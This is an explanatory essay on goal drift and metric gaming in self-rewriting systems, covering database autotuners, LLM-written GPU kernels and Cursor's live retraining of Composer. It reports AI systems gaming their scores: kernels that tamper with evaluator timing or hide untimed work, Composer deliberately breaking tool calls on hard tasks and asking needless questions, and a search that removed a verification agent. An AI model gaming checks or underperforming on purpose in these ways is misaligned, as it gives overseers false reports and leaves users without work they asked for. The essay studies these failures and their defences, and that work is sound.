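# Goal drift in systems that rewrite themselves to optimize a live metric

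## The self-rewriting loop and the ways its goal can drift

A self-rewriting system is a computer system that makes lasting changes to its own settings, code, prompts, memory or weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training) and keeps the changes that improve a particular number. That number might be the response time of a website, the share of suggestions that users accept, or a score on a set of test problems. It stands in for something that the system's operators care about but cannot measure directly or fast enough. Goal drift in such a system is a growing gap, over successive versions, between what the system in effect pursues and what its operators want from it. A system can drift without having intentions, because a series of changes that push its behavior in some direction is enough.

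The *target* is the outcome the operators want. The *live metric* is the number used to choose between versions. Operators measure it on the running system or on a test that stands in for that system. A *rewrite* is any lasting change the system makes to itself.

Imagine a public library whose website lets readers search the catalogue. The target is that readers quickly find the books they need. The live metric, which the library computes every hour, is P95 latency, the response time that 95 percent of requests stay under. It is 800 milliseconds when the library hands the site over to an automatic tuner.

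### One cycle

Each cycle starts by measuring the *incumbent*, the version now running. A *proposer*, which may be a search algorithm or a language model, then generates a *candidate* replacement, such as a version with a larger cache. The candidate serves a slice of the traffic for an hour or runs through a test set. A *gate* compares its results with the incumbent's and accepts or rejects it. If accepted, the candidate becomes the new incumbent and the cycle repeats. The next candidate is an edit of this new version rather than the original, so it starts with everything the last change introduced.

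Let v0, v1, v2, ... be the successive versions, J(v) how well version v serves the target, and M(v) its measured score, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. The simplest gate replaces the incumbent v with a candidate c if M(c) > M(v). This rule does not use J. Even when judged by the metric alone, the rule can go wrong, because a candidate may score higher only because it was measured during a quiet hour. Adopting a candidate that is not actually better than the incumbent is a *false acceptance*.

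More careful designs check whether an update is authorized as well as whether it is useful. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which feedback from a run produces a set of candidate updates, and a selection step then picks one or none of them based on a usefulness score and an authorization check. On their account, a useful change still needs permission to spread. They add that passing the check shows compliance only with the controls that exist at that moment, which may omit things that users or operators need.

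### Three kinds of system

An autotuner is the simplest case. *OPPerTune* (Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues) describes a service at Microsoft that adjusts the configuration of applications already in use. In the paper's example, a web server and a database share one machine, and the tuner divides memory and processor time between them to lower hourly P95 latency. Each round, it picks a set of values, waits for the application to report a single number for the period, and updates its policy for picking values. For a numerical setting, it tries points close to the current best. For a setting with separate options, such as which items a cache discards first, it favors options that have scored well and occasionally tries one at random. No separate step approves a choice before it takes effect, so a bad one runs for its hour, scores badly and becomes less likely to be picked in the next round.

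The tuner doesn't need access to the application's code or information about how the number is computed. This makes it easy to attach to almost anything, including databases, but the number is all it has to go by. In tests on a social networking application, the tuner cut P95 latency by more than half compared with settings that experts had chosen before deployment.

When developers retrain a model on live feedback, they change its weights instead of its settings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new model for regressions and deploys it. The rewards shape the new model before it is tested, and the tests use different criteria from the rewards.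 Cursor can therefore deploy a model with a habit that the rewards encourage and the tests do not cover.

The remaining kind is an agent that edits its own program or instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits this agent's cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and follows a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) through it. The agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. It identifies this habit from its own records, drafts a prompt that requires tests before submission, tries the prompt on held-back coding tasks, and keeps it if the results are good. Later versions inherit the instruction. A reminder for a single submission would not count as a rewrite, because it would not outlast the task.

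Pu and colleagues then consider an agent that instead revises the rule it uses to select its own training examples, or the procedure that revises such rules. Either change affects how the agent makes later changes. Working systems of this general kind exist. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code and is scored on coding benchmarks.

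### Goodhart's law

The trouble with steering by a stand-in is older than any of these systems. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, recount. ("Target" in that sentence means the thing one optimizes, which for a self-rewriting system is the live metric.)

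*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a score can fail to serve the goal behind it. The regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its errors, as with the candidate that had a lucky hour. The extremal effect occurs when a score reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. The causal effect occurs when the optimizer's own action breaks that relation, as when someone chooses sites by wind speed and then builds enough windmills to change the wind. The adversarial effect occurs when another party with different aims exploits the score.

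How bad it gets depends on the errors. Write M(v) = J(v) + ξ(v), where ξ is the discrepancy between score and target. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask what J one should expect among versions that score above some threshold m, as m rises. If J and ξ are independent and both follow a bell curve, the answer for large m is about

m × Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(ξ)).

So if the target varies three times as much among candidates as the error does, about three quarters of a very high score is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the target keeps rising along with the score. But the correlation between M and J among the top scorers falls toward zero, so the score no longer distinguishes good candidates from the best ones. The outcome is worse in another of their cases, where the error has a heavy tail (enormous errors are rare but not negligible) and large errors tend to go with low values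 of J. Expected J then falls toward its minimum as the score rises.

For a chain of versions on a common scale, the quantity to watch is

D(n) = [M(vn) − M(v0)] − [J(vn) − J(v0)],

the part of the recorded gain that the target does not share. A positive D is no proof of harm, since J may still be rising. Nor can operators read D off a dashboard, because they have no direct measurement of J; they can only estimate it with occasional independent checks.

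The formulas describe a single selection from a fixed pool. A self-rewriting system draws each new pool from around its recent winners, so a shortcut that is selected once becomes a starting point for the next search. *SpecBench* (2026) describes this risk in coding agents, where an edit can pass the tests while violating the intended specification, and repeated selection can amplify the shortcut. *Metric gaming* means raising the metric without advancing the target, intentionally or not. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between the two as a property of the evaluator that widens as the search intensifies. An evaluator that was adequate for a weak proposer may therefore fail with a stronger one.

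### Where the goal is kept

Part of a self-rewriting system's goal is in the evaluator, the code and data that compute M. Other parts may be in written instructions, such as a prompt, a memory file or a rule in the control code, or in the model's weights, as habits left over from earlier training, such as declining certain requests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the agent itself into the model's weights and a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Edits to the scaffold are usually quick and easier to reverse than retraining, which is slow and changes behavior broadly.

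Drift depends on who can edit each place. Designers have mostly kept control of the evaluator. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite even its own self-improvement procedure, but in their main experiments they fixed the evaluation and the rule that selects which versions to build on, for stability and safety. They name opening up these parts as future work. When the system cannot edit the evaluator, its data or the gate, these make up the *protected layer*.

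A self-rewriting system may or may not be able to change its own written instructions. In the setup of *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), each iteration starts from the previous iteration's code but reloads the agent's instructions. Those instructions can include a "value statement" that gives general guidance for decisions the task and its metric leave open. Other coding agents can edit their own prompts, so any guidance there lasts only until the agent changes it.

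A rule stored in the weights is even harder to maintain. A reviewer has no line of text to compare with last week's, and the training algorithm changes many weights at once in response to rewards that may be unrelated to the rule.

### Three routes to drift

If a rewrite can't change the evaluator, the evaluator keeps computing the same M, but M may diverge from J. Anything the evaluator leaves out has to be stored in instructions or weights, where a rewrite can erase it. If a rewrite can change the evaluator or the gate, it can change the standard itself. The library's website can go wrong in all of these ways.

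**The metric diverges from the target.** A candidate cuts off every search after 300 milliseconds and shows whatever it has found by then. P95 falls from 800 to 310 milliseconds. Popular novels still come up, but a search for an obscure pamphlet, which used to take two seconds, returns an empty page. The measurement is accurate, and the gate applies its rule correctly in accepting the change. Over the following weeks, readers with difficult searches give up on the site and ask at the desk. Fewer requests then reach the cutoff, so P95 improves again without any change to the site. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the severe form of the law, in which a higher score goes with a worse outcome, may apply to essentially any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm modifies. A protected layer does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues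 acknowledge that hiding the final test tasks from their hyperagents stops direct leakage but does not eliminate gaming of the score that drives the search for better agents.

**Rules inside the system disappear.** Suppose the tuner is a coding agent whose instruction file has a line requiring the site to check a reader's permissions before showing restricted records. The library regards this as an *invariant*, a property that every version must have, but P95 does not measure it. One candidate shortens the file to save on running costs and drops the line. The site behaves as before and every test passes. Three versions later, another candidate removes the permission check from the code and saves 40 milliseconds. A reviewer who looks only at that edit sees a reasonable optimization, because the instruction that would have ruled it out is already gone.

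Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a selection process that ignores relevant constraints can keep updates whose safety assumptions don't hold in new uses. They present this as a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. When a system changes its weights, it can lose safety behavior without deleting any line of code or instructions. Pu and colleagues point to findings that even benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data) can weaken a model's safety behavior.

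**The metric or the gate changes.** Suppose the agent can also edit the monitoring code. A candidate starts timing each request when the server begins work on it, whereas the old code started when the request arrived. Recorded P95 latency drops to 120 milliseconds, but readers wait as long as before. The edit may not look like cheating, since many engineers would defend that definition of server latency. But the new and old scores measure different things, so comparing them at the gate is no longer meaningful. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest form of this metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. An edit to the gate does damage more slowly. If it lets candidates through after 50 requests instead of the 50,000 the library had required, no score changes that day, but every later decision carries a higher risk of false acceptance.

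### Decay, and losing the thread

A service can also get worse without being rewritten. Somashekar and colleagues list the usual reasons, which are that developers add features, the user population and its habits shift, and the underlying hardware changes. In this ordinary performance decay, the version stays the same and J falls because conditions have changed, which is why operators install a tuner. To tell decay from drift, the library could run v0 again beside the current version and judge both by an independent check, such as whether a sample of readers found their books. If v0 now serves readers better than the current version, changing conditions can't fully explain the decline.

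Researchers also use "goal drift" for an agent's departure from its goal within a single long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language model agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, gave them one goal, such as low carbon emissions, and then exposed them to news and emails that favored another, such as profit. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, though every model tested drifted to some degree. This drift doesn't carry over, because each new run starts from the same prompt and weights. *SAHOO* (2026), by contrast, applies the phrase to systems that improve themselves, where the drift builds up from version to version.

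Drift within a single task can become lasting drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and found essentially no drift over 30 steps of the same pressure. But when those models took over a run in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted, many of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the settings. The experiment involved no saved memory, but an agent that stores notes from a task in which it drifted gives its successors much the same kind of context, turning a temporary lapse into a lasting change to the system. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) separates such lasting errors from mistakes within one task, because a single bad update can affect many later decisions, well outside the situation that produced it. In its experiments, the failures were concentrated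 in a few lines of descent, so average performance could improve while individual lines suffered severe losses of ability.

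## Cost-minimizing tuners and the costs they do not measure

The library's website stopped finding obscure pamphlets because an abandoned search added almost nothing to P95 latency. Any autotuner can make this kind of trade. It looks for the configuration x with the lowest measured cost C(x), which might be response time, money or energy. (In the earlier notation, M = −C.) A typical tuner chooses what to try next using a statistical estimate of how the cost depends on the settings.

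The full cost is C(x) + U(x), where C(x) is the measured cost and U(x) covers everything else the operators care about. The tuner moves from x to x′ whenever C(x′) < C(x), however much U rises. If U were unrelated to C, it would be as likely to fall as to rise. But in computer systems, lowering C often raises U, because protections such as saving a spare copy, checking a permission or recomputing a doubtful result take time or memory. A well-run system starts with its protections switched on, so a tuner could remove many but has few left to add.

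### The settings OtterTune could not touch

OtterTune was a commercial service that tuned databases with machine learning. A database has hundreds of settings, and the best values depend on how people use it. The company reported that one PostgreSQL database ran three times as fast after tuning as with Amazon's default settings.

Van Aken (2021), in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, explained why the company kept some knobs out of the tuner's reach. A database normally writes the record of a customer's payment to disk before confirming the payment, which takes time. If an operator turns this step off, the database confirms the payment at once and writes the record later, so a crash in between erases a payment that the customer believes went through. Van Aken wrote that the algorithms would learn that turning this step off makes the database faster, but could not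 determine whether the added risk was a problem because they do not measure lost data. This was a prediction about an unrestricted tuner, and Van Aken did not report an actual loss.

OtterTune's developers therefore barred the tuner from changing several knobs. On MySQL, these included the knobs that control disk writes at commit (the moment a transaction becomes final) and the protective second copy of data made as it is written to disk. On PostgreSQL, they included the knobs that ensure updates physically reach the disk and that save whole pages of data to the log. With page saving off, a system failure can corrupt data silently. Even a crash might then not show up in the tuner's measurements, since a database can return wrong records as quickly as right ones.

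The company limited the range of other knobs. It calculated memory limits from the available hardware, because allocating too much can crash the database, and it kept many timeouts within safe bounds. By the end of the year, OtterTune (2021) also let users review each recommended change. The service discarded the changes they rejected, applied the accepted ones to the database, and learned from the results. A person can therefore refuse a risky change, but only if they recognize the risk from the knob's name and value.

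### When a penalty is enough

A tuner's trials can reveal little about a rare loss. Suppose an online shop's database crashes once every 200 days (4,800 hours) on average, and a tuner tests each configuration for an hour. Only about one trial in 4,800 will include a crash. Turning off disk writes saves the shop $2 an hour in server costs, but each crash with the writes off costs it $48,000 in lost orders and repairs, an average of $10 an hour. The change therefore leaves the shop $8 an hour worse off. Even if the tuner tests it for 100 hours, there is a 98 percent chance that the results will show only the saving. The test would have to run for about 600 days to have a 95 percent chance of including a crash.

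Adding actual losses to the score barely helps. The score would be correct on average over many years, but in almost every trial it would still be better with the writes off. The shop has to charge for the risk instead, by adding $10, based on its crash records, to the cost of every hour with the writes off. The tuner then rejects the change after a single trial.

In general, a tuner with a penalty term minimizes C(x) + λP(x), where P measures a harm or risk and λ is its price. It rejects a change if the added penalty exceeds the saving. The price need not be exact. In the shop, any charge above $2 an hour gives the right decision, so the estimate can be almost five times too low and still work. But if the shop assumes one crash every 2,000 days, the charge falls to $1 and the tuner turns the writes off. It also turns them off if a new storage system raises the saving to $12. Turning them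 off would be sensible if $48,000 covered the damage from a crash, but disastrous if a crash could close the business.

A penalty therefore suits harms that operators can measure or estimate for each trial and would accept for a large enough gain, such as extra memory use. An outright ban makes more sense when the harm is rare, severe and hard to reverse, and nobody can justify a particular penalty for it. But a ban can also rule out reasonable choices. As Van Aken acknowledges in the list, someone running a speed test may reasonably turn off MySQL's protective copy, since the test data matters less. A ban also works only if someone can name the dangerous choices in advance. OtterTune's developers could do this because a database has a finite list of knobs.

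Designers can combine penalties in the score with limits, and some database tuners, including OnlineTune and CATune, search within limits. Cheng, Liu and colleagues did both in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), where they used language models to improve a program that compresses another model's weights. Their score balanced storage against the compressed model's accuracy, but it dropped to zero if a solution exceeded any of several limits, including 2.5 bits per stored number. The program started at 2.64 bits and finished at 2.49, with accuracy almost unchanged. The search stopped just inside the limit, where an optimizer tends to end up when going further would still improve the score. Operators should therefore set a limit they would be content to run at permanently.

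### Tuners that write GPU code

Some tuners search over programs instead of settings. A common task is to speed up kernels, the small programs that do machine learning's heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench, a widely used test set, contains 250 such tasks, each with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A generated program passes if its outputs match the reference's on sample inputs, and its speedup is the reference's running time divided by its own. These measures leave out memory use, errors smaller than the test's tolerance, and behavior on inputs unlike the samples. Nobody can list the dangerous choices in advance, because the tuner can pick any program a language model can write.

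In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to raise this speedup. In each round, the model received two earlier programs with their scores, compared them and wrote a new one. The new program's speed was the reward used to adjust the model's weights, and successful programs joined a pool of examples for later rounds. The researchers grouped the pool by score, and the chance of drawing from a group grew exponentially with its average score. A program with a falsely high score could therefore influence later programs through both the weights and the examples.

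In the first implementation, 82 of the 250 generated programs did some of their work where the timer did not record it. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall, although the computation itself was no faster. Other programs reused stored answers or made the problem smaller.

To protect against noisy measurements, Li and colleagues ran each candidate and the reference in random order on a dedicated GPU for half an hour. They repeated any suspiciously large speedup on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 percent. Repetition catches a lucky measurement but not a timing gap, which gives the same wrong answer on every GPU. To address the gap, they made the timer wait for all of a program's work to finish. They also had a second model inspect any program whose reward jumped and compare it with the three most similar known exploits. Finally, they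 capped large rewards so that no single program could dominate training.

The final system reached a median speedup of 1.42 over the standard reference programs. The average was higher, at 3.12, because of a few very large speedups of up to 120-fold. These figures do not come from retiming the 82 flawed programs, so the difference between 18 and 3.12 does not measure how much of the original gain was false.

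Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia built a harder target. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculated for each of 235 problems the shortest time the hardware should allow, based on how much arithmetic the problem requires and how much data has to move. If that limit is L, a baseline program takes B and the candidate takes K, the score is

S = (B − L) / [(K − L) + (B − L)].

A candidate that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit L is 50 microseconds and the baseline B is 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 0.67. If a candidate appears to take 40, either the limit or the measurement is wrong, so Lin and colleagues treat such results as a reason to investigate. This check does not depend on the timer, but it won't reveal a false gain unless the measured time falls below the limit.

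Lin and colleagues then had language-model agents work on the problems in rounds, letting each new group start from valid solutions found earlier. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. Of these, 259 calculated at lower precision than the task specified, and 134 edited the evaluator itself by tampering with its timing functions. Another 100 moved work to a separate GPU queue, where it went untimed, and 67 reused answers from the correctness check. The 14.5 percent includes only what the checks caught, and it is a share of all submissions, not of the winning programs.

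Lower precision is the least clear-cut of these. Some problems do not need the full precision of their data format, and Lin and colleagues allow a program to use less if it meets tight accuracy limits. The same reduction may be a sensible optimization in one application and a harmful loss of accuracy in another, depending on what the operators need.

The remedies also restrict legitimate programs. To prevent hidden work, the evaluator bars submissions from using several GPU queues at once, although legitimate code can use them to run tasks in parallel. Lin and colleagues accept this because heavy language-model kernels usually gain little from the technique. Their choice of memory manager can also disadvantage programs written outside PyTorch on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory. These restrictions resemble OtterTune's bans, but here the designers give up some real speed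 to keep the measurement reliable.

### False gains without gaming

A loop can follow a bad score even when no program has exploited anything. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, checked the kernels that seven language models wrote in May 2026. Each model had five attempts at every KernelBench problem, and its fastest correct program counted. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules. After two corrections this fell to 0.88, so its programs were slower on average than ordinary PyTorch.

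Zhang and colleagues made two corrections. First, they made the reference faster. The usual test ran PyTorch without a hardware mode that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern Nvidia GPUs with little loss of accuracy. Engineers can turn this mode on with one line of code, so a generated program could look impressive just by using it or something like it. Second, they tested programs on hidden inputs, which they made by enlarging, shrinking or reversing the sign of the usual numbers. One of GPT-5.5's programs had scored a 374-fold speedup by skipping the calculation on inputs like those in the standard test, and it failed on the negative numbers.

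The faster reference accounted for most of the drop. On the 97 usable problems that chain several operations, it lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. Hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the faster reference brought it to 0.90. Across the whole set, the change of reference alone affected 21.2 percent of problems and the hidden inputs alone affected 11.6 percent. A check for cheating would have missed the larger error, the benchmark's choice of reference.

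Some programs failed the hidden tests because of an ordinary engineering tradeoff between speed and accuracy. To normalize a set of numbers, GPT-5.5 used a well-known formula for their spread that needs fewer passes through memory but loses accuracy when it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. The error stayed below one ten-thousandth on the usual inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them. This is close to the case of the disk writes, because the program saved time by giving up numerical stability and the standard inputs did not expose the loss.

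The metric also left out memory use. Among GPT-5.5's correct programs, 28 percent had a higher peak GPU memory use than PyTorch. A program that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may fail in production, where several operations share the same memory. A penalty for memory use could work well, since memory is easy to measure and operators will often trade some of it for speed.

Real improvement was still possible under the corrected tests. In a number format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on the chained operations. One of its strategies was to merge several steps to avoid moving data in and out of memory. This ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch in that format, but only about a fifth as fast as PyTorch in the standard format. So the value of even a sound change can depend on the test conditions.

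Zhang and colleagues allowed only a single response per attempt, with no feedback, so they did not test repeated rewriting. They expect feedback to produce better programs, but warn that a model told which hidden tests it had failed could adjust its programs to fit those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

### Tuners scored in a simulator

Running every candidate on a real data center would be slow, expensive and risky, so many tuners use a simulator, a program that predicts how each candidate would perform. Cheng and colleagues' compression program is an example of what they call AI-driven research for systems, in which a language model proposes algorithms and an evaluator runs them on sample workloads. Most of this research uses simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than real systems and small enough for a language model to read and edit.

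In *Let the Barbarians In*, a follow-up covering ten tasks, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the approach produced a program that redistributes work among GPUs as evenly as a proprietary one but makes its decisions 13 times faster. They also report up to 35 percent greater savings from a scheduler that runs jobs on cheap cloud computers that may become unavailable at any time. When they evaluated candidate schedulers of this kind on only one pattern of availability, the resulting schedulers overfit and did worse on workloads outside the test.

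Cheng and colleagues' clearest example of metric gaming came from a team of language-model agents that writes software. The score was 1 / (1 + the number of recorded failures), and the failures included mistakes in verification, the step in which an agent checks the work. The original team succeeded on 40 percent of programming tasks. Two searches that could alter the agents' roles and communication raised this to 47 and 53 percent. A third search, which could also change which agents were on the team, removed the verification agent, and success fell to 30 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the removal to the penalty on verification failures, which disappear when no agent verifies the work. The search could not alter the evaluator, but the score counted verification's mistakes without counting its benefit.

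Simulators can also favor the wrong candidate when no program games them. Suppose a simulator predicts cost C(x) + e(x), where e is its error. Its comparison of designs a and b is then

[C(a) − C(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)].

The simulator's error can reverse the ranking of two designs unless it is the same for both, in which case it cancels. In a hypothetical example, design A takes 100 milliseconds and design B takes 110, but the simulator ignores delays on a shared network, which account for 5 milliseconds of A's time and 20 of B's. The simulator therefore predicts 95 milliseconds for A and 90 for B, and the tuner picks B even though it is slower.

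Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can recognize when such an error matters. They took a simulator of the software that serves language models to many users and introduced one error at a time, for instance by giving each pair of GPUs its own network link where the real design had them share one. They built 29 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair had the same four candidate designs, error and recommendation from the faulty simulator, but different workloads. According to the original simulator, the recommendation was right for one workload and wrong for the other. A model that always followed the recommendation would score 50 percent.

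With the faulty simulator, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 86 percent. The other eleven models scored between 49 and 67 percent, although nearly all of them did almost perfectly with the correct simulator. Many mostly accepted the faulty simulator's recommendations. In about a quarter of the responses that identified the error, the model still chose the wrong design, sometimes by rejecting a recommendation that was sound despite the error.

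Telling a model to look for faults had a similar side effect. When Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the system's description, it found the error in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It overturned 59 of 87 bad recommendations, up from 34, but kept only 60 of 87 good ones, down from 76. Part of the gain in catching errors came from rejecting recommendations more often.

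These results come from one kind of system and seven deliberate errors, and the standard of correctness was itself a simulator. Hwang and colleagues also asked for only a single choice among fixed designs. They raise the possibility that in a repeated search, the winning candidates would tend to be those that benefit most from the simulator's mistakes, so a reviewer would see a selection skewed toward such candidates. They suggest testing whether review by a language model improves such a search.

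### Would better evaluators solve the problem?

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues conclude that generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators", and recommend stronger verification and more varied tests. The GPU studies support this view well. Timing all of the work closed the measurement gap that had produced CUDA-L1's false speedups, and hidden inputs exposed programs that worked only on the usual ones. Two language models acting as judges agreed on only six suspects among the 453 apparently fast programs that survived the KernelBench-Verified corrections, and four of the six proved to be real exploits.

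Better tests can also detect rare harms. The online shop could deliberately crash a test copy of its database during every trial and count the missing orders. A loss that used to appear once in 4,800 trials would then appear routinely, and the shop could estimate what it costs without waiting years for evidence.

But designers can write such a test only for a failure they have thought of. Li and colleagues say that exploits become apparent only after training starts, and users on a public code site, not the research team, found one of the exploits in CUDA-L1. Lin and colleagues still require a person to review any program before it becomes a new baseline, because new exploits occasionally appear. That review matters especially in a loop, where every later candidate would be judged against an exploit that became the baseline.

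Evaluation also has to balance accuracy against speed. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a crude, fast evaluator and passing the designs that score well to more accurate ones, ending with the real system. The last stage can reject a design that only looked good in simulation, but it never tests a better design that the crude stage rejected. Tests on real hardware may also be inconclusive. When Hwang and colleagues ran four scheduling policies eight times each on two GPUs, one clearly started responses fastest, but the differences in total output were too small to show which policy was best.

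GPT-6 Astra's success on SIRIS is reason for some optimism, since the progress that strengthens proposers can also strengthen reviewers. But accurate evaluation does not determine how to weigh one good against another. Cheng and colleagues struggled with this when distributing tasks among GPUs, where they had to choose the relative weight of an even distribution and a fast decision. They propose showing researchers pairs of solutions, such as a faster one and a fairer one, and inferring the weights from their choices. This could give a tuner better weights for speed and fairness, but a researcher comparing the two solutions would have no reason to consider lost data unless someone had already thought to measure it.

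## Systems retrained on their own users' reactions

One way to deal with an incomplete score is to let users judge the system's output. A programmer who deletes a suggested change has judged it by whatever matters to them at that moment, including things nobody thought to measure. Cursor used such reactions to retrain its coding model, Composer. But users can approve of something that serves them badly, and a system they use every day can change what they do and want.

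### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that a simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but not the person who directs the work. The company therefore added training on real use, which it described in March 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor that August, according to *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* in The Information. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build on November 30.

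Cursor retrains its model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. The editor records what users do with the model's work. In each cycle, Cursor turns the latest reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and deploys it if it passes. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version.

One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor's engineers built from their own coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. CursorBench scores code quality and how the agent interacts with the user, as well as whether the code works.

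Jackson and colleagues retrain quickly because they want to train on users' reactions to the same version they are adjusting. Reactions to an older version make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller changes is noise. The figure for lasting edits is also ambiguous. If it is the share of edits that users keep, a model could raise it by attempting only safe edits.

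### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer, Cursor's coding model, reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. If the chance of success is p, a genuine attempt scores on average

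p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A broken call scores 0, so failing on purpose pays whenever p is below one half.

The model might receive 100 tasks, 50 easy (a 90 percent chance of success) and 50 hard (30 percent). If it attempts them all, it can expect 60 successes and 40 failures, for a score of +20. If it breaks the call on every hard task, it can expect 45 successes and 5 failures, for a score of +40. Breaking the calls therefore doubles the expected score, while users can expect to get a quarter fewer tasks done.

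Training can produce this habit without rewarding a broken call. Each failure on a hard task makes a genuine attempt at such tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call now scores −1, so a genuine attempt is better whenever p is above zero. Breaking the call on the 50 hard tasks would bring the total to −10, compared with +20 for attempting everything.

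This penalty is weaker in long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes sessions with hundreds of tool calls, in which one bad call barely affects the final reward. So for a later version, Cursor added a correction at the point of the error. It inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, and observes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint.

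Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which was harder to fix than its other method. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened.

Jackson and colleagues could not simply treat every question as a failure, because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. If a question in the illustration scores −0.4, asking scores better than attempting the task only when 2p − 1 is below −0.4, or p is below 0.3. This penalty limits when the system asks, but the chance of success is a poor guide to whether a question is useful, because a request can be clear and still hard to carry out. They changed the reward to stabilize the behavior, but they do not give the new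 formula.

The same arithmetic can also benefit users. Cursor had earlier used live retraining on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model earns more by showing nothing when p is below 25 percent. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. For the same amount of typing, this means about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and far fewer unwanted ones. The reward formula alone can't distinguish Tab staying silent when it has nothing useful to suggest, which programmers want, from Composer abandoning a task they have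 given it, which they don't.

### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step in collecting data or calculating rewards can be flawed. But they argue that gaming is harder to sustain in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving." In their view, each attempt at gaming therefore reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

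Real requests remove the kind of gaming that exists only because a task is artificial. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor counted these as gaming, but a programmer who had really lost a function would probably welcome the help. With real requests, programmers can also check much of the work themselves by running it.

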